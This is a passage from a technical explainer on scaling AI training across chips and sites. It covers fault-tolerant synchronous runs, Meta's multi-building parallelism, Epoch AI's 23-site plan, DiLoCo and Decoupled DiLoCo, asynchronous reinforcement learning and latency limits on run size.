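The formula is only approximate when the losses are large, but it shows why faster restarts matter more than better checkpoints. If interruptions come every 20 minutes on average, 10-minute restarts alone take up about half the time. If they come every 3.5 minutes, the next one usually happens before the restart finishes.

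Google shortened the interruptions when it trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data centre. According to Google's 2025 technical report on the model, hardware failures often interrupted the run several times an hour. The software then dropped the affected slice, a block of connected chips, and continued training on the rest. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more to wait for replacement machines, and training ran at about 97 percent of full speed until the slice came back. Data parallelism makes this possible because the remaining copies of the model are complete and up to date.

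Google's chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to dropping and restoring slices, and the other half to rare cases in which that process failed. Of the computed steps, 4.5 percent were repeats or steps that engineers later undid while debugging the model. Useful steps therefore took up about 89 percent of the run, close to Llama 3's figure despite the more frequent failures.

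Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers. This is more dangerous than a crash because the all-reduce adds the wrong numbers to the shared gradient, and every copy of the model then takes the same bad step. Google's software recomputed the 0.25 percent of steps with suspicious results and found hardware errors in 6 percent of the recomputed steps.

### Llama 4 in several buildings

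Meta trained Llama 3 on GPUs in one building, but for Llama 4 it used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divided the work and what might change over longer distances.

Links between buildings are slower and fewer than links inside them. An oversubscription ratio of 1:4 means that the links can carry only a quarter of the data that the GPUs behind them could send at once. In Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, the ratio between buildings ranged from about 1:3 to 1:8. Inside a building, 99 percent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds, and between buildings, 99 percent arrived within 85 microseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in glass fibre, so a message can travel at most about 17 kilometres in 85 microseconds.

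Meta arranged the types of parallelism by how much communication each can tolerate:

- Tensor, context and expert parallelism stay inside a zone, which is a part of a building with fast connections.
- Pipeline parallelism runs between the zones of a building.
- Data parallelism runs between buildings.

Data parallelism suits the longest links because all of its exchange except the first layer's can overlap with arithmetic. A pipeline has to exchange activations and gradients for every micro-batch and every group of layers. In Meta's large runs, this would mean hundreds of exchanges between buildings in each step, and a delay in any one can leave the next stage idle.

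With this arrangement, 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings. Li and colleagues report that Meta has run jobs of this size with high GPU utilisation since it trained Llama 4. They considered only methods that leave the result of each step unchanged, so that model developers don't have to wonder whether the network has affected training.

Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens. A batch of 60 million tokens contains about 7,300 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which is too few to occupy 100,000 GPUs through data parallelism alone. The GPUs would have to work in groups of about 14 on each sequence.

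### When the pipeline should cross between buildings

Whether data parallelism or a pipeline works better between buildings depends on the batch size, because data parallelism sends the same amount of data regardless of the number of micro-batches, while a pipeline sends more with each one. Meta's team tested this with a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. With a batch of 176 sequences, the two were about equally fast up to a ratio of 1:4, and data parallelism was 28 percent faster at 1:16. The gap closed with a batch of 88, and the pipeline was faster with smaller batches.

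Mixture-of-experts models can also reverse the choice. Data parallelism has to exchange the gradients of all the experts, including those that a given token never used. Per layer, this comes to about

4h² + 3 × h × w × E

numbers, where h is the hidden size, w is the width of one expert and E is the number of experts. With a hidden size of 4,096 and experts of width 2,048, the formula gives 470 million numbers for 16 experts and 3.3 billion for 128. A pipeline sends only the activations, which are 4,096 numbers per token in both cases.

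In a test with a 40-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 128 GPUs, running the pipeline between the buildings was faster than data parallelism beyond a ratio of 1:4. With 128 experts and a ratio of 1:16, the speed-up was 49 percent. Llama 4 is also a mixture of experts, but that alone doesn't favour the pipeline, because data parallelism can be as good or better when the links are less congested or there are fewer experts.

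Li and colleagues also built a program that searches for the best layout. Its largest gain over Meta's own settings was 65 percent, for the small model on 64 GPUs. For the 100,000-GPU job, the program kept data parallelism between buildings. Simulations showed a gain of only 1 to 8 percent, mostly from using fewer pipeline stages, so Meta's engineers had evidently tuned the large job well by hand.

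### What changes over hundreds of kilometres

Longer links between buildings slow training more when the network loses packets. Meta simulated the 100,000-GPU job with the latency between buildings raised from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the delay over about 200 kilometres of fibre. On a perfect network, the increase lengthened each step by 7 percent with data parallelism between buildings and by 10 percent with a pipeline. When the network lost 0.02 percent of its packets, the same increase lengthened each step by 30 percent with data parallelism and 93 percent with a pipeline.

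The damage comes from how the usual network protocol repairs a loss. The sender detects a missing packet only after a round trip, then resends that packet and everything after it. The further apart the buildings are, the longer this takes. Li and colleagues report that packet losses are more than 20 times as common between Meta's regions as inside a building.

Distance can also leave much of a fast link's capacity unused. One NVIDIA network card can track only 512 packets in transit per connection when it spreads them over several routes. At 4 kilobytes each, that is 2 megabytes. If a packet takes 1 millisecond to arrive, the connection can carry at most 2 megabytes per millisecond, or 16 gigabits a second, however much capacity the fibre has. Opening several connections between the same two GPUs helps, as long as the cards and switches can handle them.

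Another remedy is to keep a full set of weights in each building, divided among its GPUs. The GPUs then fetch weights locally, and only gradients already summed within each building have to travel between buildings. This takes more memory. On Meta's 17-billion-parameter model, it was slightly slower when the links between buildings were only moderately scarce, and 7 percent faster at a ratio of 1:16.

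### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Developers have a strong reason to put up with these difficulties. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centres because one site cannot supply enough power and cooling.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is the most detailed public plan for a synchronous training run over long distances. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together they could supply 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 racks of 72. A ring of fibre 4,800 kilometres long would connect the sites.

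The plan is to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each site holds the whole model and processes its share of every batch. The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens comes from Bergsma's fit. The rest follows step by step:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
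| Steps | 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days / 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits / 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Travel time around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 0.024 seconds |

The sites send data both ways round the ring at once, so each link carries about one gradient in each direction per step. The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, just under Epoch AI's limit of 0.25 seconds, or 5 percent of a step. Even if none of it overlapped with computation, a 100-day run would take at most 5 days longer.

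A link of 6 petabits a second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the network switches about $120 million. The data centres would cost $90 billion to build, and the racks of GPUs another $150 billion. The network would therefore add less than half a percent to the cost of construction.

Epoch AI doesn't expect developers to prefer this arrangement, because a single campus is simpler to run and can support methods that need more communication. But in the United States, requests for grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build the largest sites they can get power for, and to link several once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

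### How well the plan holds up

The cost estimate leaves out the transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits a second, with a transceiver at each end, so 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's figure for the entire network. Epoch AI also seems to underestimate the cost of the amplifiers. It allows up to $4.8 million for them, or $80,000 per location if the signals need amplifying every 80 kilometres, and each location has to serve about 120 pairs of fibres. But even a network ten times as expensive would cost less than 5 percent as much as the data centres, so the conclusion about cost still holds.

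Epoch AI's assumption that one wavelength of light can carry 800 gigabits a second over fibre looks sound. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre link and found that one wavelength can carry 52 billion 16-bit numbers a second, or about 830 gigabits. Switches are also improving, and *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, October 2026) presented a Meta switch with a capacity of 102.4 terabits a second, twice that of the model in Epoch AI's budget.

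Reddy also found that training may not need such exact data. With 5 bits per number instead of 16, the link carried three times as many numbers, and the final loss rose by only 0.4 percent. With 3 bits, it rose by 5.2 percent. The test used a network of 22,000 parameters, and the sites exchanged updates only after every 50 steps, as in the low-communication method DiLoCo. The result is a reason to test shorter numbers in large synchronous runs, but it doesn't show that they work there.

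Packet loss may be a bigger problem than capacity. Neighbouring sites in the ring are about 209 kilometres apart on average, which corresponds to Meta's simulation with 1,000 microseconds of latency. In that simulation, steps became 7 percent longer without packet loss, similar to Epoch AI's 5 percent, and 30 percent longer with a loss rate of 0.02 percent. Epoch AI assumes about one transmission error per exchange and a protocol that resends only the missing data, so the plan needs better links and protocols than those Meta simulated.

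The batch size is a large extrapolation, at 17 times that of DeepSeek-V3 for a training set more than 130 times as large. Zhang's fit, which allows only 20 percent extra data, gives a batch of about 280 million tokens. The run would then need 7.2 million steps of 1.2 seconds each, and the exchange would take up to 18 percent as long as the arithmetic, instead of 5 percent. More fibre could reduce this, since only the 0.024 seconds of travel time is fixed. Keeping the larger batch would use data less efficiently. By the 2018 trade-off formula, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum amount of data, so the model would learn about as much from the 2,000 trillion tokens as from 1,000 trillion in small batches.

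Epoch AI also assumes that coordinating the chips within each site is a solved problem. An average site would have 160,000 GPUs, more than the 100,000 that Meta had to spread over several buildings. The plan is based on 1,500 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 30 percent of the peak for 8-bit arithmetic. Fan and colleagues reached 1,060 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 12,288 newer GPUs, and at that speed the run would take about 140 days. Better hardware may make up the difference, since NVIDIA measured Vera Rubin at up to twice the GB300's speed per GPU in November 2026.

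The plan's most serious omission is chip failure. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 seconds, or every ten steps. At one interruption per chip per year, it would be interrupted every 9 seconds. Google's method of dropping the affected chips stops a run for tens of seconds each time. If every failure stopped all 23 sites for 30 seconds, the cluster would be idle for 30 of every 80 seconds even at Llama 3's rate.

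## 2023 to 2026: training that does not wait for every machine

In a synchronous run over 23 sites, a failure at one site stops the other 22. Low-communication training reduces this dependence by having groups of chips train their own copies of the model for many steps and combine them only occasionally.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, adapted federated averaging, a 2017 method for training on data held in many separate places, to language models. One round works as follows:

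1. All groups start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each group takes H steps on its own data with AdamW, without contacting the others. In the main experiment H was 500.
3. Each group i subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives Δ_i = θ − θ_i.
4. The groups average these differences in an all-reduce. The average, Δ, is the "outer gradient".
5. An outer optimiser uses Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and updates θ. Every group copies the result and starts the next round.

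If the outer optimiser is plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the new θ is the average of the groups' weights. Plain SGD worked poorly, and Nesterov momentum, which adds up the outer gradients of past rounds, worked best. Google's later papers use a momentum of 0.9, and one of them uses an outer learning rate of 0.4. With these two settings together, a first outer gradient of 1 moves θ by 0.76. If the outer gradient stays at 1, the move per round grows towards 4, which is four times as far as the groups move by themselves.

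Each exchange is as large as an ordinary all-reduce but happens only once every 500 steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each chip receives 28 gigabytes every 500 steps instead of at every step, an average of 56 megabytes per step.

### Compared with a larger batch

Eight groups, each with a batch of 512 sequences, process as much text per step as one run with a batch of 4,096. If the groups average after every step (H = 1) and use plain SGD, DiLoCo is the same as data-parallel training with the larger batch. The difference comes from letting each group follow its own noisy small-batch gradients for more than one step before averaging.

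Douillard and colleagues compared the two on a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary steps, they continued training in four ways. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| Continued training | Text processed | Steps in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 512 | 1 × | 64,000 | 16.23 |
| Batch of 4,096 | 8 × | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight groups | 8 × | 64,000 | 15.02 |
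| Batch of 512, more steps | 8 × | 512,000 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than the large batch with the same number of steps and the same computation. But Douillard and colleagues describe tuning only the outer optimiser and leaving the rest of the training set-up unchanged, and Shallue's team had shown in earlier disputes that a large batch is easy to beat when its learning rate was chosen for a small one. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the last row, where the model learned more from the same amount of text by taking the steps one after another. DiLoCo, like a large batch, therefore gives up some learning to save time.

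Adding groups also brings diminishing returns of the same kind. Going from 8 groups to 16 lowered the perplexity from 15.02 to 14.91. With 64 groups it was 14.96, although that run used eight times as much computation as the run with 8.

The method was less sensitive to other choices. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Giving each group text on different topics, instead of a random share, made little difference to the final result.

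### Does it still work for larger models?

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters. The groups synchronised every 30 steps. Charles and colleagues tuned the learning rates and batch size for each model up to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the trends to predict settings for two larger ones. All the runs for a given model used the same amount of text. Some of the final losses were:

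| Parameters | Ordinary training | One group | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

The penalty for splitting the run into eight groups shrank from 3.9 percent for the smallest model to 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion parameters. With two groups, DiLoCo overtook ordinary training.

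The column for one group serves as a control. A single group has no other group to synchronise with, so it is an ordinary run with an additional momentum update every 30 steps. It beat ordinary training at every size, so some of DiLoCo's advantage does not come from spreading out the work, and a developer with a single cluster could get it too. Compared with one group, splitting the 10-billion-parameter run in two did not raise the loss, and splitting it in four raised it by 0.010.

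Whether the penalty keeps shrinking is less clear. Charles and colleagues fitted a power law to the losses for each number of groups, and the fits predicted that four groups would overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters. When they ran the training, the loss with four groups was 0.18 percent higher than with ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. The prediction for four groups was therefore wrong in its first test, though both runs used predicted settings and better tuning might close the gap.

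DiLoCo can also use larger batches. According to the fits, the best total batch at 10 billion parameters is 3.2 times that of ordinary training with two groups and 4.6 times with four. Each group's share is 1.6 or 1.2 times the ordinary batch, respectively. So DiLoCo lets more chips work on the run mainly by giving each group a batch of about the usual size.

### Sending a little at a time

DiLoCo exchanges are rare, but each one sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronises them at different times. With two fragments and H at 100, for example, one fragment is synchronised at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. A model with 108 layers and three layers per fragment has 36 fragments, so each exchange is 1/36 of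 the full size.

The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each group blends it with its current weights, because those have changed since the fragment was sent. The groups send their differences as 4-bit numbers but add them up in 32 bits.

In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, this version kept the chips computing 95 percent of the time over links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 100 gigabits a second for the smallest model and 300 for the largest. The simulation ignored the network inside each site. The training experiments used two groups and models with up to 4 billion parameters. Douillard and colleagues report about the same quality as with ordinary training.

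Cheaper links may not matter most to a well-funded developer, since the network is a tiny part of the cost in Epoch AI's plan. Failures are the more serious problem, and neither version of DiLoCo solves it, because every group must still wait for all the others at each exchange.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed that wait. Its groups of machines, called learners, never communicate directly with each other during normal training. Each sends its weights to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared model. This resembles DistBelief's parameter server, except that the learners send weights rather than gradients. Each learner applies a gradient to the same copy of the model it was computed on, so no gradient is stale.

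The experiments divide the model into 24 fragments and synchronise each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step:

1. Each learner trains on its own data. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum. In most of the experiments, one learner was enough.
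3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for others. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own version and carry on.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. The learners expect each new fragment two steps after it was due, so the spare time is

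2 × time per step − time to reach the quorum − time to exchange the fragment

If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 4 seconds, 5 seconds are left. The syncer can wait for most of that time without delaying any machine.

When the syncer combines the changes, it weights each learner by

tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A learner that stopped for half the time has processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps, and gets half the healthy learner's weight. A learner that kept running after losing half its chips has also processed 12 million tokens, but in 24 steps at half the batch size. It gets only a quarter of the healthy learner's weight, because the smaller batches made its steps noisier.

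Simple averaging makes the shared model's updates too small when there are many learners. The learners' changes point in almost perpendicular directions, and the average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is shorter than each one by a factor of √M. With 16 learners, the shared model would move only about a quarter as far as each learner did. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on a set of text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

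### What the simulation shows

The team simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, each of which suffers one interruption a year on average. The table gives the goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful steps. An "elastic" run drops failed slices of chips, as Google did for Gemini 2.5:

| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
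| Synchronous, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A cluster of 2.4 million chips has an interruption every 13 seconds. In an elastic synchronous run, each interruption halts the whole cluster for tens of seconds while it reconfigures. When the chips are split among 16 learners, an interruption halts only one group of 150,000 chips, and each group is interrupted every 3.5 minutes. This is why the goodput of 86 percent is close to the 88 percent of a single elastic run on 150,000 chips.

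These figures depend on the assumed failure rate. The rate in Meta's Llama 3 run was about a sixth as high, and at that rate 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 410,000 do in the simulation. With 410,000 chips, the simulated goodput is roughly 75 percent for the elastic synchronous run and about 97 percent for 16 learners. The 2.4 million chips would therefore do about 1.3 times as much useful work with 16 learners as in the elastic synchronous run, compared with 2.15 times at the failure rate in the table.

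### What the team trained

The goodput figures, including those for 2.4 million chips, are simulated, but the test scores come from real models trained on roughly a thousand chips. Those training runs replayed failures generated by the simulator. For each failure, the software removed the corresponding share of the batch, and learners that came back after an outage started from old weights.

The longest comparison at the larger sizes used a model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text and images:

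| Training | Simulated chips | Simulated goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Synchronous, elastic | 1.2 million | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| 8 learners | no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| 8 learners | 1.2 million | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are small, and neither method is consistently better. Training with eight learners also matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models.

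The evidence for 16 learners, which give the best goodput, is weaker. The team tested them on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. Under the failures of a 2.4-million-chip cluster, the model trained with 16 learners scored 53.4 on text and 34.3 on images, compared with 54.6 and 37.3 for eight learners and 55.1 and 38.2 for ordinary training without failures. The team expect larger models and more data to reduce this loss. More data did help eight learners, which were slightly behind ordinary training at 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion. No one has repeated that test with 16 learners, so on the current evidence their goodput of 86 percent comes with some loss of quality.

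After further training, the 5-billion-parameter models from Decoupled DiLoCo scored about three points lower than the ordinarily trained one on a test of knowledge, but 5 to 12 points higher on school mathematics. Most of the favourable results for DiLoCo come from the group that invented it. Outside Google, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tried a variant with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source software for training a small chatbot cheaply. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, that variant did worse than the ordinary method even before the later stages of training.

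### Slow chips and borrowed chips

The grace window proved its worth in a test with two generations of TPU. The slowest learners were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of artificial variation:

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | no | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | no | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 learner | yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

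Without the window, the syncer usually combined the work of only one learner at a time, and the resulting model was much worse. Waiting briefly let the syncer include enough of the other learners' work to restore the quality, without leaving any chip idle.

Learners can also join and leave during training, so a developer can use chips that are free only at certain hours. In one test, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 for half of the computation. The run took 62 percent of its original time, as expected if adding the chips caused no delay. Ordinary data-parallel training took 80 percent, and smaller additions made it slower than adding no chips, because it took time to bring in the new chips and exchange gradients with them.

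Machines can exchange less precise numbers with little effect on the loss, up to a point. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

### Larger models and longer distances

Others have trained models with more than the 10 billion parameters Google has reported. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues trained it in 2026 with a variant of DiLoCo, over the internet, on machines whose owners did not have to trust one another.

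The clusters could also be much further apart than Epoch AI's sites. Light in glass fibre travels 14,500 kilometres in 0.07 seconds, a small delay compared with a training step of several seconds. The amount of data is the greater obstacle at such distances. If two clusters that far apart trained a model with 32 billion parameters over a link of 10 gigabits a second, sending one 16-bit gradient would take 51 seconds. A DiLoCo exchange in 4-bit numbers would take 13 seconds, and the clusters would need one only every few dozen or few hundred steps.

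### Reinforcement learning as two separate jobs

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines than the training described so far. After learning from existing text, a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks. In a typical step, the model generates several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and an update to the model makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

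Writing the answers takes much of the computation. The machines that do it need a copy of the weights, and they send back text instead of exchanging gradients. An answer of 10,000 tokens, with the probability the model gave to each token, is about 80 kilobytes. A 16-bit gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, as much as 800,000 such answers. The new weights are as large as the gradient, but they travel in only one direction and can arrive late. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way, using answers written on GPUs provided by contributors around the world.

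Synchronous reinforcement learning leaves many chips idle, because a model writes one token at a time and the update has to wait for the longest answer. Suppose the answers in a batch average 5,000 tokens and the longest has 30,000. If each answer has its own place on a chip and all the places run at the same speed, the places are in use only a sixth of the time on average. At 50 tokens a second, the longest answer takes ten minutes, and adding chips doesn't shorten that time. A larger batch makes an even longer answer more likely.

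### Learning from old answers

Asynchronous systems assign some GPUs to generating answers and others to training. The generating GPUs start a new answer as soon as they finish one, and the training GPUs update the model whenever they have a full batch. The model has changed by the time a batch is full, so the answers in it come from weights that are several updates old.

The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

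probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token is weighted by 1.5 in the update, because the current model would write it 1.5 times as often. A few tokens can have very large ratios and dominate the update, so most methods cap the ratio or ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a certain range.

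AReaL, a system that researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group published in 2025, treats these two purposes separately. It uses the ratio to the old model to correct for staleness, but limits the size of each update by comparing the new model with a recent version. Using the old model for the limit would pull the new one back towards outdated weights. AReaL also limits how far ahead the writers can get. It trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, and the final models were as good or better.

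PipelineRL, from the software company ServiceNow, loads new weights into the machines that generate answers while they are mid-answer, so the end of a long answer comes from a newer version of the model than the beginning. On 128 GPUs, the model learned about twice as fast as with a conventional set-up.

The limit on staleness also limits how often the model can be updated. If an answer takes ten minutes to write and its first tokens may be at most eight updates old, the model can be updated at most once every 75 seconds on average, however many chips there are. Asynchronous systems remove most of the idle time, but they don't shorten the time it takes to write a long answer.

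### Batch size and the final result

The largest public study of these choices is ScaleRL, which a team from Meta and several universities published in October 2025 after more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They described each run with an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the score at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. A change in the method can therefore make a run faster or raise the ceiling.

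Asynchronous training mainly made runs faster. Of the settings they tried for PipelineRL, the team chose a maximum staleness of eight updates.

Larger batches did the opposite, slowing the early part of a run but raising the ceiling. Suppose two runs start at a score of 0.30 and have b = 2. The small-batch run has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway from 0.30 to its ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run has a ceiling of 0.65 and gets halfway after 6,000. The small-batch run leads by 0.45 to 0.34 after 2,000 GPU-hours, but trails by 0.60 to 0.65 after 50,000. A researcher who chose between them after a short trial would pick the wrong batch size, much as Chen and colleagues had found for learning rates in 2016.

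Models trained with small batches also did worse on separate tests, where their scores stopped improving while they were still getting better at problems like those they had practised on. This differs from the 2018 theory of the critical batch size, in which a larger batch saves steps but never improves what a model can eventually learn. In reinforcement learning, using extra machines to generate answers may therefore improve the finished model as well as shorten the run.

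## 2024 to 2026: estimates of the largest run that fits in a fixed time

A developer can train a larger model by training for longer or by using more chips. Runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and software would be obsolete by the end of a longer one. Most of the growth therefore has to come from adding chips.

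Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out how large a three-month run could become. An experiment would take millions of GPUs, so they built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a model among the chips and picks the fastest. They found two limits:

- Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 500 times the compute of Llama 3 405B, moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic, and the GPUs spend more and more of their time waiting.
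- Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the run cannot finish in three months on any number of GPUs, because the fixed delays in its steps add up to more than three months.

Both figures rest on optimistic assumptions. The simulated GPUs never fail, the router always spreads tokens evenly over the experts, and the simulation leaves out part of the work in the attention layers.

### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

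Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and requires a chip to move about 3d² numbers to and from its memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data moved only to a quarter. An H100 GPU can do about 300 multiplications and 300 additions in the time it takes to move one byte, so with 8-bit numbers it stays busy only while d is above about 900.

Larger runs leave each GPU with smaller matrices. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with twice as many parameters needs four times the compute, and so four times as many GPUs if training still has to finish in three months. But at the same batch size, the arithmetic in each step only doubles, so each GPU does half as much per step.

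Erdil and Schneider-Joseph looked for the smallest piece of work that still keeps a server of eight GPUs busy. The piece is a block of weights with w rows and w columns, which the server applies to m tokens at a time. With speed in FLOP per second, their formula for the largest efficient run of an ordinary model comes to

compute = (batch / layers × server speed × time / (w² × m))² / 1,920

The speed of the network between servers determines w, which is about 26,400 for H100 servers. Memory speed determines m, which is about 590. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, the estimate for the largest run that fits in three months is 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

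Both w and m grow with the server's arithmetic speed, so a faster chip lowers the limit unless its memory and links keep up. The H100 server has a lower limit than its predecessor, the A100 server, because it does arithmetic about three times as fast but its memory and network are only about twice as fast.

The table gives the simulator's results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the limit where utilisation drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. NVLink is NVIDIA's name for the fast links inside a server.

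| Hardware | Ordinary models | Mixtures of experts |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

For ordinary models, shorter delays alone raise the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. By 2026 NVIDIA had extended NVLink from 8 GPUs to racks of 72, a step towards the conditions in the fourth row. Its GPUs had also become faster at arithmetic, which has the opposite effect.

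A developer can go past this limit by accepting lower utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. If it falls with the fourth root, 16 times as many GPUs would run at half the utilisation and still do eight times as much work.

### Why delays set a hard limit

Adding GPUs doesn't shorten the delays in starting and finishing a computation or in passing data between chips. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's tests on an A100, even a tiny matrix multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds. An exchange between chips adds at least a few microseconds, and they put the total at 9 microseconds. In a very large run, tensor parallelism splits each multiplication across many chips, so every multiplication incurs this delay.

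The limit follows in four steps:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20 × N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that takes 20 × N / B steps.
2. In the simplified model, each layer has two multiplications that must happen one after the other in the forward pass, and two more in the backward pass. With L layers and a delay of δ, a step takes at least 4 × L × δ.
3. All the steps must fit into the available time T, so (20 × N / B) × 4 × L × δ ≤ T.
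4. Solving for the number of parameters gives

N ≤ T × B / (80 × L × δ)

Epoch AI works this out for a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers, 9 microseconds and three months (7.9 million seconds), and gets a model of 365 trillion parameters, which it rounds to 400 trillion. Training it would take 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the run would use 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 2 × 10³¹ with the rounded figure.

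Current runs are far from this limit. Kimi K2 took about 231,000 steps, and a three-month run with that many steps could spend 34 seconds on each. Low-communication training would not remove the limit, because each group of chips must still take its steps one after another and work through every layer at each step. It would help only if it let the whole run use a larger batch.

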